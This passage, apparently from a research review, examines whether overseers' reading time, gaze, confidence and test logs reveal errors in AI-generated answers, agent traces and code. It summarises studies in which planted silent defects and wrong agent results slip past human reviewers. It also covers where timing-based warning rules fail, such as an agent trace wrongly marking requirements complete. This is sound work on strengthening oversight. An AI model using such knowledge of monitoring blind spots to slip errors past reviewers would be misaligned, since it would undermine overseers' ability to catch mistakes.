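When Theta gave only an answer, people spent significantly less time on wrong answers than on correct ones. The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often seemed more plausible than its correct ones. Participants agreed with 78% of the wrong answers and 67% of the correct ones. They were also more confident when Theta was wrong, so confidence ratings would have been just as misleading as time spent.

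Adding sources reversed the difference in time. Kim and colleagues suggest that some people found a conflict between Theta's answer and a source and spent time resolving it. This fits the idea that people can react to an error only if they have some way to recognise it.

A rule that flagged slow responses would therefore tend to flag wrong answers when Theta gave sources, but correct ones when it gave only an answer. Even with sources, the rule would be unreliable, because the differences of 8 or 9 seconds are small compared with the standard deviations of more than a minute.

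The interface could record whether people open sources, which is more specific than how long they spend. People who opened a source spent about twice as long on the task, and they answered correctly 37% of the time when Theta was wrong, compared with 24% for those who were offered sources but didn't open any. The groups weren't randomly assigned, so some of the difference may be because more careful people opened sources. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. An overseer's manager could see from a log of clicks that nobody had checked an answer's sources, which is more useful than knowing that someone spent 80 seconds on it.

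Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta wrote that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which put the share at about half. Participants agreed with 70% of the wrong answers that had a self-contradictory explanation and 83% of those with a consistent one. The time they spent did not differ significantly, so here their answers were a better sign of an error than their time on task.

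Time on task doesn't show which part of a response people looked at, so gaze might still reveal a reaction that total time doesn't. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Eyes Can't Always Tell*, tracked the eyes of 54 people who judged whether claims were true. Each person saw supporting evidence for 12 claims, four with correct AI advice, four with incorrect advice and four with none.

Participants reported slightly more mental effort with incorrect advice than with correct advice (an average of 3.38 vs. 3.18 on a seven-point scale). Their confidence was similar with incorrect advice (5.79) and correct advice (5.93), and higher than without advice (5.22). The advice had no significant effect on their accuracy, which was 82% when the advice was wrong and 77% when it was right. Having the evidence on screen may have protected them from the bad advice.

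Sun and colleagues used the gaze data to predict people's effort, confidence and accuracy, not whether the AI was wrong. The relationship between gaze and these outcomes changed with the type of advice, so a model trained on all the data together did not work consistently across conditions. Adding information about each participant, such as their experience with AI and tendency to trust technology, improved predictions for new people.

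The researchers also tested a system that uses a separate model for each condition. Choosing the right model requires knowing whether the AI's advice is correct, and an overseer who knew that would not need the gaze data.

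## Programmers who oversee a coding agent

Programmers who work with a coding agent can run the code, test it on their own examples and ask the agent about it, as well as read it, so time and gaze are only part of the record they leave. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded nearly all of this activity in an experiment with 36 programmers. The researchers also knew which code contained a silent defect and who repaired it, so they could compare each measure of the programmers' activity with the outcome.

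### Six tasks with an agent

Six participants rated themselves as beginners in Python, 23 as intermediate and 7 as advanced. Each participant used the agent to write six short functions, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct in one task and contained a silent defect in another. In the third, it had an obvious fault that made the automatic checks fail, and a comment pointed out the problem. The researchers varied the order of the tasks and showed participants their results after the first round. Each function had to pass the checks before participants could hand it in, but the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

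One function had to calculate each club member's total by adding approved charges, subtracting refunds and ignoring cancelled charges. In the silently defective version, the agent's code ignored refunds too, so a member with a $50 charge and a $50 refund would have a total of $50 instead of zero. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily expose the error. Testing a cancelled charge wouldn't either, because the code handled those correctly. Participants had to test a refund or spot the mistake in the code.

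Smart glasses recorded the participants' gaze, and a watch recorded their heart activity and breathing. The interface logged code changes, test runs and the participants' messages to the agent, while other software recorded keystrokes and cursor movements. After each task, participants rated how confident they were in the result and how thoroughly they had checked it.

### How defects got past the programmers

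The participants repaired 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The rate varied widely between tasks. Nine of 12 participants repaired the billing function, but only one of 12 repaired a function that merged overlapping class times. That function also wrongly merged back-to-back classes, because it used "less than or equal to" instead of "less than".

Dissanayake and colleagues traced what happened in each task and found that few of the 43 failures came from doing nothing. The failures break down as follows.

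| What the participant did | Failures |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, for example by rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced a result that exposed the defect, but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect, but didn't repair it successfully | 4 |

In 37 of the 43 failures, the participant had done more than the task required. Most of these participants would have looked like careful overseers in a log that only counted checks.

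Programmers with more Python skill repaired more of the silent defects. Beginners repaired 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. The beginner and advanced groups were small, so the exact figures are uncertain. Experience with AI agents had no detectable link to success, which suggests that people don't learn to spot an agent's mistakes just by using agents a lot.

Participants repaired 51% of the silent defects in the second round, compared with 28% in the first. They went beyond the compulsory checks about as often (in about 92% of tasks in the first round and 91% in the second), but they recognised the defect more often. Some of the improvement may come from practice, and some from seeing their first-round results. One participant who had failed a task without realising it began to suspect a trap, which is a reason to expect less vigilance in ordinary work.

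A visible failure may also have made participants more alert, but only briefly. They repaired 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had contained an obvious fault, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the researchers treat the result as suggestive.

Participants' confidence gave almost no warning of failure, because they usually felt sure of their code even when they had failed. Their average confidence rating in the first round was 4.30 when they repaired the defect and 4.12 when they didn't. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 for repaired defects and 3.49 for the others. The sixteen participants who repaired one silent defect but not another rated their checking 0.93 points more thorough on the one they repaired.

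Asking "How thoroughly did you check this?" therefore provides information that asking "How sure are you?" doesn't. However, people who have just found and fixed a defect have good reason to call their checking thorough, so the rating may partly reflect that success.

### Why repaired defects took longer

Time on task was the clearest signal. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they repaired the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. The difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for the round, the task's position and repeated measurements of the same people. In their model, an increase in time of presumably one standard deviation was associated with 5.32 times the odds of a repair (95% credible interval 2.50 to 11.35).

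This is the opposite of the pattern that a warning based on slow reading would rely on. A rule that flagged the longest tasks would mostly flag code whose defects the programmer had already repaired, so finding the remaining defects would require flagging the shortest tasks.

Even then, detection may have caused the time difference, because someone who noticed the problem with refunds still had to correct the code, or ask the agent to, and then test the new version. Suppose every participant takes 5.8 minutes to decide whether the code is right, and those who find a defect take another 5 minutes to repair it. Total time would then separate repaired from unrepaired defects perfectly, but the first 5.8 minutes would not help predict who would succeed. To rule this out, researchers would need to compare how long participants worked before they first showed that they had noticed the defect. The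 logs record code edits and test runs, so this analysis may be possible, but the published comparison uses the time spent on whole tasks.

Time spent on a function was also a poor guide to whether participants had reviewed it adequately. They spent an average of 8.7 minutes on the class-times function, which had a silent defect that only one of them repaired, and 6.1 minutes on the billing function, which most of them repaired.

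For an overseer, the most useful comparison would be between missed defects and correct code. Dissanayake and colleagues report that completion time differed between silently defective and correct code, but not in which direction or by how much. Even a large difference could be misleading, because the silent-defect tasks include those in which the defect was repaired. Silent-defect tasks took 7.8 minutes on average, and those with an unrepaired defect took 5.8. If tasks with correct code also took 5.8 minutes, the silent-defect tasks would be 2 minutes longer overall, but completion time would not help an overseer find the defects that got through.

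The keyboard recordings suggest that most of the extra five minutes were pauses. Participants spent 62.2% of the time not typing when they repaired the defect and 42.5% when they didn't, a difference of 1.29 standard deviations. Applied to the average task times, these shares come to about 6.7 minutes without typing and 4.1 minutes with it when they repaired the defect, compared with about 2.5 and 3.3 minutes when they didn't.

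The researchers suggest that participants may have used the pauses to read the code, return to the requirements or think about unusual cases. Participants may also have been waiting for the agent to make a correction. If every task requires about 3 or 4 minutes of typing, the share of time without typing rises as the task gets longer, so the pauses may add little to what total time already shows. Typing speed and the distance the cursor moved didn't distinguish repaired from unrepaired defects.

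### Time and confidence when nobody has to make repairs

If repair work explains much of the time difference, the difference should shrink when people only have to judge an agent's output. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small experiments with Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. The agent records its steps in a trace, with explanations and screenshots.

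The first experiment showed that people can easily miss a small error in a long trace. Twelve employees of a large technology firm asked the agent, among other things, how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong result. Most often, the agent had failed to find the youth price and had estimated it instead. Only half of the participants affected by this error noticed it.

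In the second experiment, participants judged finished answers using different summaries of the trace. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers when the summary was a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when it was a list of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between the summaries, so the comparison is rough. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable, and a flowchart draws attention to the process.

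The researchers then built an interface around the list of requirements and assumptions, with links to the evidence for each one. They tested it on 12 new participants, who judged four answers with the new interface and four with one much like the original. Half of the answers were wrong. The table shows average times and confidence ratings on a seven-point scale. The numbers of judgements are calculated from the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report.

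| Judgement | Number, original / new | Time, original | Time, new | Confidence, original | Confidence, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caught error | 13 / 13 | 271 s | 230 s | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Missed error | 11 / 11 | 252 s | 234 s | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Correct answer accepted | 22 / 24 | 208 s | 211 s | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Correct answer rejected | 2 / 0 | 151 s | – | 1.50 | – |

Overall accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, only two more correct judgements out of 48, because participants wrongly rejected two fewer correct answers. They caught 13 of the 24 errors with each interface. They caught them about 41 seconds faster with the new interface, but with so few judgements, the true effect could be anywhere from much faster to slightly slower.

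The time results fit the idea that repair work lengthened the programming tasks. In the web-agent study, people using the original interface spent only about 8% longer on errors they caught than on errors they missed, and with the new interface they spent slightly less time on the errors they caught. The programmers spent 86% longer on defects they repaired. But the two experiments differ in other ways, and the web-agent study had a soft limit of five minutes per answer, which probably reduced the time differences.

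The table also allows the comparison missing from the programming experiment. People spent longer on the wrong answers they accepted than on the correct answers they accepted, by 43 seconds with the original interface and 24 seconds with the new one. A difference like this could warn an overseer about a missed error. But there were only 11 missed errors per interface, and the times had standard deviations of about 60 to 90 seconds, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The wrong answers also belonged to different questions from the correct ones, and those questions may have taken longer to check whether or not the agent had answered them correctly.

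Confidence was more informative, but only with the original interface. People were 1.4 points less confident in the wrong answers they accepted than in the correct ones, so asking how confident they were would have exposed some of their mistakes. With the new interface, they were slightly more confident in the wrong answers. The researchers suggest that the green check marks beside completed requirements may have contributed. These also appeared when the agent's trace wrongly recorded a requirement as complete. An interface can therefore save time and leave accuracy almost unchanged, but make an overseer's doubts less useful as a warning.

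### Gaze on defective code

Gaze was much less informative than time in the programming experiment. Dissanayake and colleagues found three differences in gaze between tasks with repaired and unrepaired defects. But when they looked only at the 16 participants who had repaired one silent defect and not the other, two of the differences disappeared and the third reversed.

| Measure | Repaired | Not repaired | Difference within the same person |
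|---|---|---|---|
| Fixations per minute | 147 | 167 | 7.4 more when repaired |
| Saccades per minute | 169 | 197 | Not reliable |
| Average size of a saccade | 7.1° | 8.4° | Not reliable |

Differences between people can produce a reversal like this. Suppose Anna usually makes 140 fixations per minute and repairs most defects, while Ben usually makes 170 and repairs few. Each makes 7 more per minute than usual when repairing a defect. Most of the repaired defects are Anna's, so the average rate is lower for repaired defects than for the rest. A rule that flagged high fixation rates for review would mainly flag Ben's tasks. Among those, it would tend to pick the ones where he had repaired the defect, not the ones that needed a second look.

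After adjusting for task duration and other differences, the researchers found a positive but uncertain link between fixation rate and repair. None of the heart and breathing measures from the watch reliably distinguished correct from defective code, or repaired from unrepaired defects.

These gaze measures cover whole tasks, including the time participants spent reading the requirements and the agent's messages, so they can't show whether someone paused at the faulty line. Smith, Wallace and colleagues (2025) examined this directly in *Human Attention During Localization of Memory Bugs in C Programs*. They gave 21 programmers reports of up to eight real bugs in large C programs, such as a failure to release memory, and asked them to find the responsible line by reading the code, without running or repairing it.

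Participants who missed the bug still looked at the faulty line. Those who found it returned to the line, spent more time on it, or both, and they looked back more often in general. This resembles the results for transposed words and false statements, where readers who caught an error spent longer on it than readers who missed it. Repair can't explain the extra time, because nobody repaired anything. But participants may have recognised the bug first and then looked again to make sure.

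The participants also knew that each program contained a bug, whereas an overseer usually doesn't know whether there is anything to find. The same limitation applies to much of the older research on code review. In 2006, Uwano, Nakamura and colleagues tracked the eyes of five graduate students as they read six C programs of 12 to 23 lines (*Analyzing Individual Performance of Source Code Review Using Reviewers' Eye Movement*). The students knew that each program had exactly one logical error. They usually read through the whole program before focusing on particular parts, and looked at 73% of the lines in the first 30% of the review. Those who hurried through this first reading tended to take longer to find the error.

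According to *Developer Reading Behavior While Summarizing Java Methods* (2019), a follow-up study also found that the time spent on this first reading is important to how quickly reviewers detect defects. This finding is useful to reviewers, but it doesn't provide a way to tell faulty code from correct code.

Other work came closer to making that comparison. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier eye-tracking experiment in which the logical correctness of code had no effect on total review time, but its readability affected how long people fixated. The paper also cites a study in which people who looked longer at buggy code found more bugs. These findings are compatible if reviewers slow down for bugs they notice and read past the others, but separate studies of different code can't establish that.

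### Reading code that is supposed to be AI-written

Programmers can take longer to review code simply because they believe an AI wrote it. Khojah and colleagues asked 32 software practitioners to review four Python files while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. Humans had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some sections as the work of a fictional AI tool. They switched the labels between participants, so some people read a section with the label and others read the same section without it.

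Participants looked at labelled code for longer, especially when it was complex. The label increased fixation time by about 5 seconds (33%) on six lines with nested conditions and by about 15 seconds (60%) on a 25-line section. It made little difference on simple code. Average saccade length barely changed, so the researchers conclude that people reviewed labelled code for longer but no more thoroughly.

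Saccade length is only a rough measure of thoroughness, since someone who reads a function twice in the same way has the same average as someone who reads it once. The researchers inserted faults into the files but did not assess whether participants found them, so the extra time may have helped or been wasted. In either case, a tool that compared labelled code with a reviewer's usual pace could flag a defect when only the label had slowed the reviewer.

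Knowing that an AI wrote the code may help programmers find errors. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 28 people, mostly students, faulty code from the AI assistant GitHub Copilot and told half of them where it came from. That half repaired 57.7% of the bugs, compared with 44.6% for the others, most of whom did not realise that an AI had written the code. In Flores Cruz's experiment on prose, by contrast, attributing a passage to an AI had no significant effect. Programmers who know that code comes from Copilot may have a better idea of what to look for, and participants in the Copilot experiment could also run the code.

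Gaze was again only weakly related to success. Participants who spent more of their reading time on code rather than comments repaired slightly more bugs, but the correlation was 0.10 and not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

People may also look less at AI-written code while writing a program with the AI. *How Readable is Model-generated Code?* (2022) compared programmers working with Copilot to programmers working with a human partner. Average total viewing time was 585 ms with Copilot, and 696 or 664 ms with a human partner, depending on the programmer's role. The paper concludes that programmers paid less visual attention to Copilot's code. The difference from Khojah and colleagues' result could come from the task, because someone who wants to finish a program may accept a suggestion more quickly than someone whose only job is to review it.

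### Unchecked code and wrong code

These experiments offer more support for using process signals to identify poor reviews than to identify wrong code. The two are easy to confuse because poor reviews are more likely to miss defects. Suppose a team receives 100 changes from an agent, 10 of which contain a silent defect. The reviewers don't know which changes are faulty, and they look at 60 briefly and 40 at length.

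| | Changes | Defects before review | Defects caught | Defects remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick look | 60 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Long look | 40 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

A record of review time would correctly show that the remaining defects are more common among the 60 changes that received a quick look, at about 7% compared with 2.5%. But a signal that the code was wrong would have to distinguish the four defective changes from the 56 sound ones. Review time can't do that, so the team would have to review all 60 again.

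*GAZEAIDE* (Albarazi, Zakharov and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype that uses a webcam to estimate which parts of the code a developer has looked at and for how long. It can display this history to the developer or help guide a review. If a developer approved a change without opening half of it, the history could show that, even if the webcam couldn't identify the exact line the developer was looking at.

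A record of viewed code shows only that someone had a chance to notice a defect. Smith and colleagues' unsuccessful programmers had looked at the faulty line, and most of the programmers who failed to repair a silent defect had carried out extra checks. What those checks covered mattered more than how many there were. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that future systems could explain what a passing check establishes and highlight untested requirements. For the billing function, a note that no test had included a refund would have pointed directly to the defect. Software could produce such a note by comparing the logged tests with the requirements, without tracking gaze.

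## Expert and novice readers of technical text

Programmers with more Python skill repaired more of the silent defects, and subject knowledge probably matters as much when people read technical prose. Readers who know the subject read correct text faster because they recognise its terms and can guess where an explanation is going. They also know enough to notice a false statement, which slows them down. Novices read correct text slowly and may read a false statement at the same pace because they don't notice anything wrong.

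Slow reading can therefore mean that an expert has found an error or that a novice is reading normally. The GREAT dataset of chatbot answers can't help distinguish these cases because it contains no mathematics or code. Three other lines of research can help, although none used AI-generated text.

### Mathematicians and students checking proofs

In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock (2012) tracked the eye movements of 12 research mathematicians and 18 first-year mathematics students at Loughborough University. Each person read six short purported proofs, with no time limit, and decided whether each was valid. The first four were all attempts to prove that if n² is divisible by 3, then so is n.

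Three of the six arguments contain clear mistakes. The validity of the other three is open to dispute.

| Argument | Mathematicians who rejected it (of 12) | Students who rejected it (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (clear mistake) | 12 | 9 |
| 4 (clear mistake) | 12 | 7 |
| 6 (clear mistake) | 12 | 10 |
| 2 (disputable) | 5 | 7 |
| 3 (disputable) | 7 | 14 |
| 5 (disputable) | 6 | 7 |

The mathematicians rejected the clearly faulty arguments all 36 times. The students rejected them 26 times out of 54 (48%) and the disputable ones slightly more often (52%), so their rejections did not distinguish clearly faulty arguments from disputable ones.

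The mathematicians disagreed about the rest. Five of them rejected the second argument, which earlier researchers had treated as a genuine proof, and they split evenly over the fifth, which concerns the integral of 1/x. One objected that it was unclear how the logarithm and the exponential function were defined in the fifth argument. Another thought the argument was probably valid but relied on many hidden assumptions. Inglis and Alcock suggest that some mathematicians may have spotted problems that others missed, or that they may apply different standards of validity. An expert may therefore look at a line for a long time because it leaves too much unexplained, even if it is true.

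### A false step that looks reasonable

The sixth argument claims to prove that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, as 5, 13 and 17 do. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. Suppose there are only finitely many such primes, and list them all.
2. Multiply them together and add 4. Call the result a.
3. Dividing a by 4 leaves a remainder of 1.
4. Every number that leaves a remainder of 1 is divisible by a prime that also leaves a remainder of 1.
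5. None of the listed primes divides a, because each of them divides the product but not the 4.
6. So a is not divisible by any prime that leaves a remainder of 1, which contradicts step 4.

Step 4 is false. The number 9 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, but its only prime factor, 3, leaves a remainder of 3.

To catch this, a reader has to notice that step 4 needs a reason the text doesn't give, and look for one. They might first check that two numbers with a remainder of 1 multiply to give another, as in 5 × 13 = 65. That is true, but step 4 needs the reverse, which is false. The primes 3 and 7 both have a remainder of 3, and their product, 21, has a remainder of 1. Knowing the theorem doesn't help, because it is true. Eight of the 18 students accepted the argument.

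### Where experts and novices looked

The mathematicians and the students did not differ significantly in total time, so total time alone would have given little reason to trust one group's verdicts more than the other's. But the two groups used the time differently.

| | Mathematicians | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Share of viewing time spent on formulas | 45% | 55% |
| Total time on formulas in all six arguments | 349 s | 370 s |
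| Average length of a fixation on a formula | 343 ms | 433 ms |
| Eye movements between lines, per argument | 79 | 53 |
| Share of reading time before the first look at the last line | 50% | 66% |

Both groups spent about six minutes on formulas. The mathematicians spent more time on the words, which contain most of the logical connections.

Even the mathematicians' fixations on formulas were about 100 ms longer than fixations in ordinary reading typically are, although differences in equipment make the comparison rough. Over 20 fixations on a formula, that adds 2 seconds. In Bohan's experiment, readers spent only 160 ms longer on a false word they had noticed than on the same word in a story where it was correct. Slow reading is therefore very weak evidence of an error in a passage full of formulas.

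The mathematicians also moved their eyes between lines about 50% more often than the students, mostly between neighbouring lines. Inglis and Alcock think the mathematicians were looking for the unstated reason that connects a line to the one before it. To test this, they counted how often each person reading the sixth argument looked from a line back to the previous one and then returned. The mathematicians made 14.9 more of these loops between pairs of lines where the second line needed a reason than between pairs where it didn't. For the students, the difference was 5.0.

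Part of the mathematicians' larger difference could come from the way loops were counted, because they looked back more in general. The researchers judged that six pairs of neighbouring lines needed a reason and two didn't, and their counts appear to be totals rather than averages per pair. Someone who looped back four times at every pair would make 24 loops where a reason was needed and 8 where it wasn't, even if they noticed no difference between the two kinds of pair.

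Even if the explanation is right, a tool that flagged every loop would mostly flag sound steps, because the loops show where an expert is checking and most of what an expert checks is correct. Only one of the six pairs that needed a reason involved the false statement.

Inglis and Alcock's analysis compares mathematicians with students. For an overseer, a more useful comparison would be between the ten students who rejected the sixth argument and the eight who accepted it. If those eight had looped back at the false step more than at the sound ones, their gaze would have shown doubt that their verdicts did not. Participants also rated how certain they were of each verdict, so researchers could test whether gaze added any information to those ratings.

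Such hidden doubts are plausible among novices. *Self-Explanation Training Improves Proof Comprehension* describes earlier research in which students rarely spent more than two minutes evaluating an argument, and some didn't think it was their responsibility to resolve their confusion. A student like that might pause at a false step, blame their own ignorance and accept the step. But confusion would presumably make them pause at many correct steps too.

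The recordings contradicted experts' own accounts of how they read proofs. In earlier interviews, mathematicians had said that they skimmed a proof for its structure before reading it line by line. In this experiment, half of the mathematicians' reading time had passed, on average, before they first looked at the last line, so they can't have been skimming first. One mathematician said afterwards that she typically scanned a proof before reading it closely, but her eye movements didn't match. Inglis and Alcock acknowledge that longer proofs might encourage more skimming. Still, an overseer's description of how they checked a text may be just as unreliable, and a recording could correct it even if it couldn't locate the error.

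### Textbook passages inside and outside the reader's field

Most technical text contains fewer formulas than a proof and gives the reader less to verify. The passages in the Potsdam Textbook Corpus (PoTeC) are closer to the chatbot explanations of scientific topics that an overseer might read. For this corpus, Jakobi, Kern and colleagues (2024) recorded the eye movements of 75 physics and biology students reading 12 passages from German university textbooks, six from each field. Twenty-eight of the students were in their first semester, and 47 were studying for a master's degree or doctorate.

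The passages averaged 158 words. The researchers removed formulas, figures and tables, and adjusted the text where necessary so that each passage made sense without them. After each passage, the students answered three questions about its content and three that required background knowledge.

Every student read passages from both fields. A biology graduate student was therefore an expert on some passages and closer to a novice on others, which makes it easier to separate the effect of knowledge from differences in individual reading speed.

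Jakobi and colleagues counted a reading as expert when a graduate student read a passage from their own field. After adjustment for each word's length, frequency and surprisal, expert readings were faster, especially in total reading time, and included fewer regressions. Words that only specialists would understand, such as "phasenrichtig" (roughly, "in the correct phase"), took longer to read even after these adjustments. A tool that adjusted only for these three properties would therefore still flag technical passages as unusually slow.

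Physics graduates were partly an exception. They looked back more often and reread for longer in physics passages than biology graduates did in biology passages. Perhaps they were trying to reconstruct what the missing formulas would have shown, or physicists are used to checking each step. The mathematicians in Inglis and Alcock's study also had shorter fixations on formulas than the students, but did not spend significantly less time overall. Expertise may make each word or formula easier to process, and experts may then use the time they save to check how the parts fit together.

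Expertise is also a matter of degree. Landwehr, Krielke and colleagues (2025) used the same recordings to study how people read compound nouns in scientific text, and suggest that experts may have an advantage even outside their own field. A physicist who has read hundreds of papers may read a biology passage more easily than a first-year student, yet be no more likely to know that one of its claims is false.

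The passages in PoTeC contain no planted errors. The corpus shows that knowledge speeds up the reading of sound text, but not whether the graduates would have slowed down at a false sentence, or by how much. Researchers could test this by making one statement in each passage false and repeating the experiment with new readers. The background questions would let them check whether each reader knew enough to notice the error.

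### When the correct statement is the surprising one

Prior knowledge can also be wrong. Under Newton's third law, two objects that push on each other exert equal forces, however different they are, but many people believe that the bigger or faster object exerts more force.

In *Reading Time as Evidence for Mental Models in Understanding Physics*, Brookes, Mestre and Stine-Morrow used this misconception to test whether students slow down at a true statement that contradicts what they believe. They gave about 150 educational psychology students four questions on the third law, then ran the main experiment with 16 who had consistently given answers based on the misconception and 14 who had answered every question correctly.

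The students read 29 short passages at their own pace, one segment at a time. In one, a mosquito hits a bus, and the last segment states that the two exert equal forces on each other. Others described objects of equal size, or concerned energy or momentum. The researchers told the students that every passage was true. The table shows the average reading time for the last segment.

| Last segment | Students with the misconception | Students without it |
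|---|---|---|
| Unequal objects exert equal forces | 3.6 s | 2.3 s |
| Equal objects exert equal forces | 2.4 s | 2.8 s |
| One object has more energy than the other | 2.6 s | 3.0 s |
| One object has more momentum than the other | 2.9 s | 3.2 s |

The students with the misconception spent more than 50% longer on the statement about unequal objects than the students who knew the law. They had no such difficulty when the objects were the same size, because the correct statement then matched their belief.

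An overseer with the misconception might therefore slow down at a chatbot's correct statement of the law and read quickly through a false claim that the bus exerts the greater force. The experiment didn't test whether such readers go quickly through the false claim, because none of its passages presented the misconception as true.

Knowledge also seems to have slowed students' reading of some correct text. The students who understood the third law were significantly slower on the energy and momentum statements than on the statement about unequal objects. In one energy passage, a monster truck about to hit a wall has a good deal more energy than the wall. Brookes and colleagues wrote these statements to seem obvious to students with the misconception, and they admit that some may seem vague to a physicist. They suggest that the better-informed students thought of more questions, such as which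 type of energy the passage meant. An expert checking AI-generated text might also pause at a claim that is true but imprecise.

Asking the students how well they had understood was again more informative than timing them. Among those with the misconception, reading time on the true but surprising statement did not reliably correlate with scores on a later quiz about the third law (a correlation of 0.16). Their ratings of how well they had understood the passages had a correlation of 0.57 with those scores. With only 16 students, neither correlation is precise. The group averaged 8.7 out of 16 on the quiz, so most of them had slowed down at the statement without learning it.

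Brookes and colleagues cite an earlier physics experiment that found no difference in how students with different prior knowledge processed text as they read. The size of the slowdown may also depend on how the text introduces the correct idea. Some later research concerns refutation texts, which describe a misconception before correcting it. According to *Refutation Texts Enhance Transfer of Knowledge*, several experiments have found that people read the correct statement faster in a refutation text than in one that doesn't mention the misconception. Brookes and colleagues wrote their third-law passages in both styles and found no such effect in students with the misconception.

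*Keeping an Eye on the Refutation Effect*, an eye-tracking study of 92 students, suggests that refutation style can also change where people spend their reading time. Readers of ordinary texts spent longer looking back within the sentences that introduced the correct information, while readers of refutation texts spent longer rereading the sentences that summed it up at the end. A chatbot can phrase the same correct explanation in either style, so an overseer's reading times could change even if the explanation's accuracy did not.

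### Comparing readers with themselves

None of these experiments had experts and novices read the same technical passages with and without an error, let alone an AI-generated one. The average times below are therefore invented. They are for a passage of about 100 words that is either correct or contains one false statement.

| | Sound passage | Flawed passage |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 30 s | 42 s |
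| Novice | 55 s | 56 s |

The false statement slows the expert by 12 seconds, but the expert still reads the flawed passage faster than the novice reads a correct one. A rule that flags readings of more than 40 seconds would flag the expert's flawed passage and everything the novice reads. A 50-second threshold would be useless because it would flag only the novice's passages, whether or not they contain errors.

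A personal baseline solves this problem by comparing each reader's time on a passage with their usual time on sound passages of the same type. The expert takes 40% longer than usual on the flawed passage, and the novice takes 2% longer. A rule that flags readings at least 20% above the reader's usual time would flag only the expert's reading of the flawed passage.

Actual reading times would vary from passage to passage. Suppose they follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 10 seconds for the expert and 15 for the novice. The two rules would then flag these shares of the passages:

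| | One threshold (40 s) | Personal baseline (20% above usual) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert, sound passages | 16% | 27% |
| Expert, flawed passages | 58% | 73% |
| Novice, sound passages | 84% | 23% |
| Novice, flawed passages | 86% | 25% |

The personal baseline removes most of the novice's false alarms, but also most of the flags on the flawed passages. The novice barely reacts to the error, so under either rule a flag on the novice's reading is almost no evidence of an error, and no adjustment can fix that. An organisation that employed both readers would gain more by giving technical passages to the expert than by improving the rule.

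The baseline has to fit the subject as well as the person. If an overseer with a physics degree recorded her baseline on physics texts, many correct biology passages would look suspicious because she would read them more slowly. The baseline should also fit the task, since even an expert may take much longer to check an argument than to read an explanation.

Collecting a baseline takes some work because someone has to verify that every passage is correct, and do so again for each new subject. If the expert's reading times vary by 10 seconds, an average over 25 correct passages will typically be off by about 2 seconds, which is accurate enough to detect a 12-second slowdown.

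The reader's habits also need to be stable, or a baseline recorded on one day won't apply on another. In *Replicate Me if You Can*, Haller, Ding and colleagues (2026) assess how reliably researchers can measure individual differences in reading on different occasions and with different methods.

A personal baseline can't correct for a reader's false belief. The students with the misconception took 3.6 seconds to read that unequal objects exert equal forces and 2.4 seconds to read the same about equal objects. If their time on the easier statement is the baseline, they took 50% longer on the other, so the rule would have flagged a correct statement of Newton's third law.

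## Turning reading time into a warning for the overseer

A personal baseline makes an overseer's reading times comparable, but someone still has to decide how slow a reading must be to trigger a warning. The right threshold depends on how much the reading times for flawed and sound passages overlap, and on how common errors are. The calculations below use assumed inputs to show how these factors interact. The most important input, the size of the slowdown, is a generous assumption.

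### What an average slowdown is worth

Suppose an overseer takes an average of 30 seconds to read a sound passage and 35 seconds to read a flawed one, and both sets of times are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 seconds. The slowdown is then half a standard deviation, or d = 0.5. Any rule that flags readings longer than a chosen cutoff also has a d′ of 0.5.

If she reads one flawed and one sound passage, the chance that the flawed one takes longer is

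Φ(d/√2) = Φ(0.354) ≈ 0.64

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x. The √2 appears because both times vary, so their difference varies more than either does alone. Guessing would give 0.5.

At work, passages don't arrive in such pairs, so the tool needs a threshold. Suppose 5% of passages are flawed, and the tool flags every reading longer than 38.4 seconds, which takes in the slowest 20% of sound passages. This threshold is 0.84 standard deviations above the average for sound passages but only 0.34 above the average for flawed ones, so it catches about 37% of the flawed passages. Out of 1,000 passages, the results would be:

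| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed (50) | 18 | 32 |
| Sound (950) | 190 | 760 |

Only about 9% of flagged passages are flawed. The lack of a flag is even less informative, because 4% of unflagged passages are flawed, compared with 5% of all passages. A stricter threshold that flags only 5% of sound passages would raise the share of correct flags to about 12%, but it would catch only 6 of the 50 errors.

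The same rule would look much better in an experiment where half of the passages are flawed. About 65% of its flags would then be correct, even though the overseer would read the same way.

Errors that the overseer misses probably slow reading much less, if at all. If d were 0.2, the rule would catch 26% of the errors, and only 6% of its flags would be correct.

### Averaging over several readers

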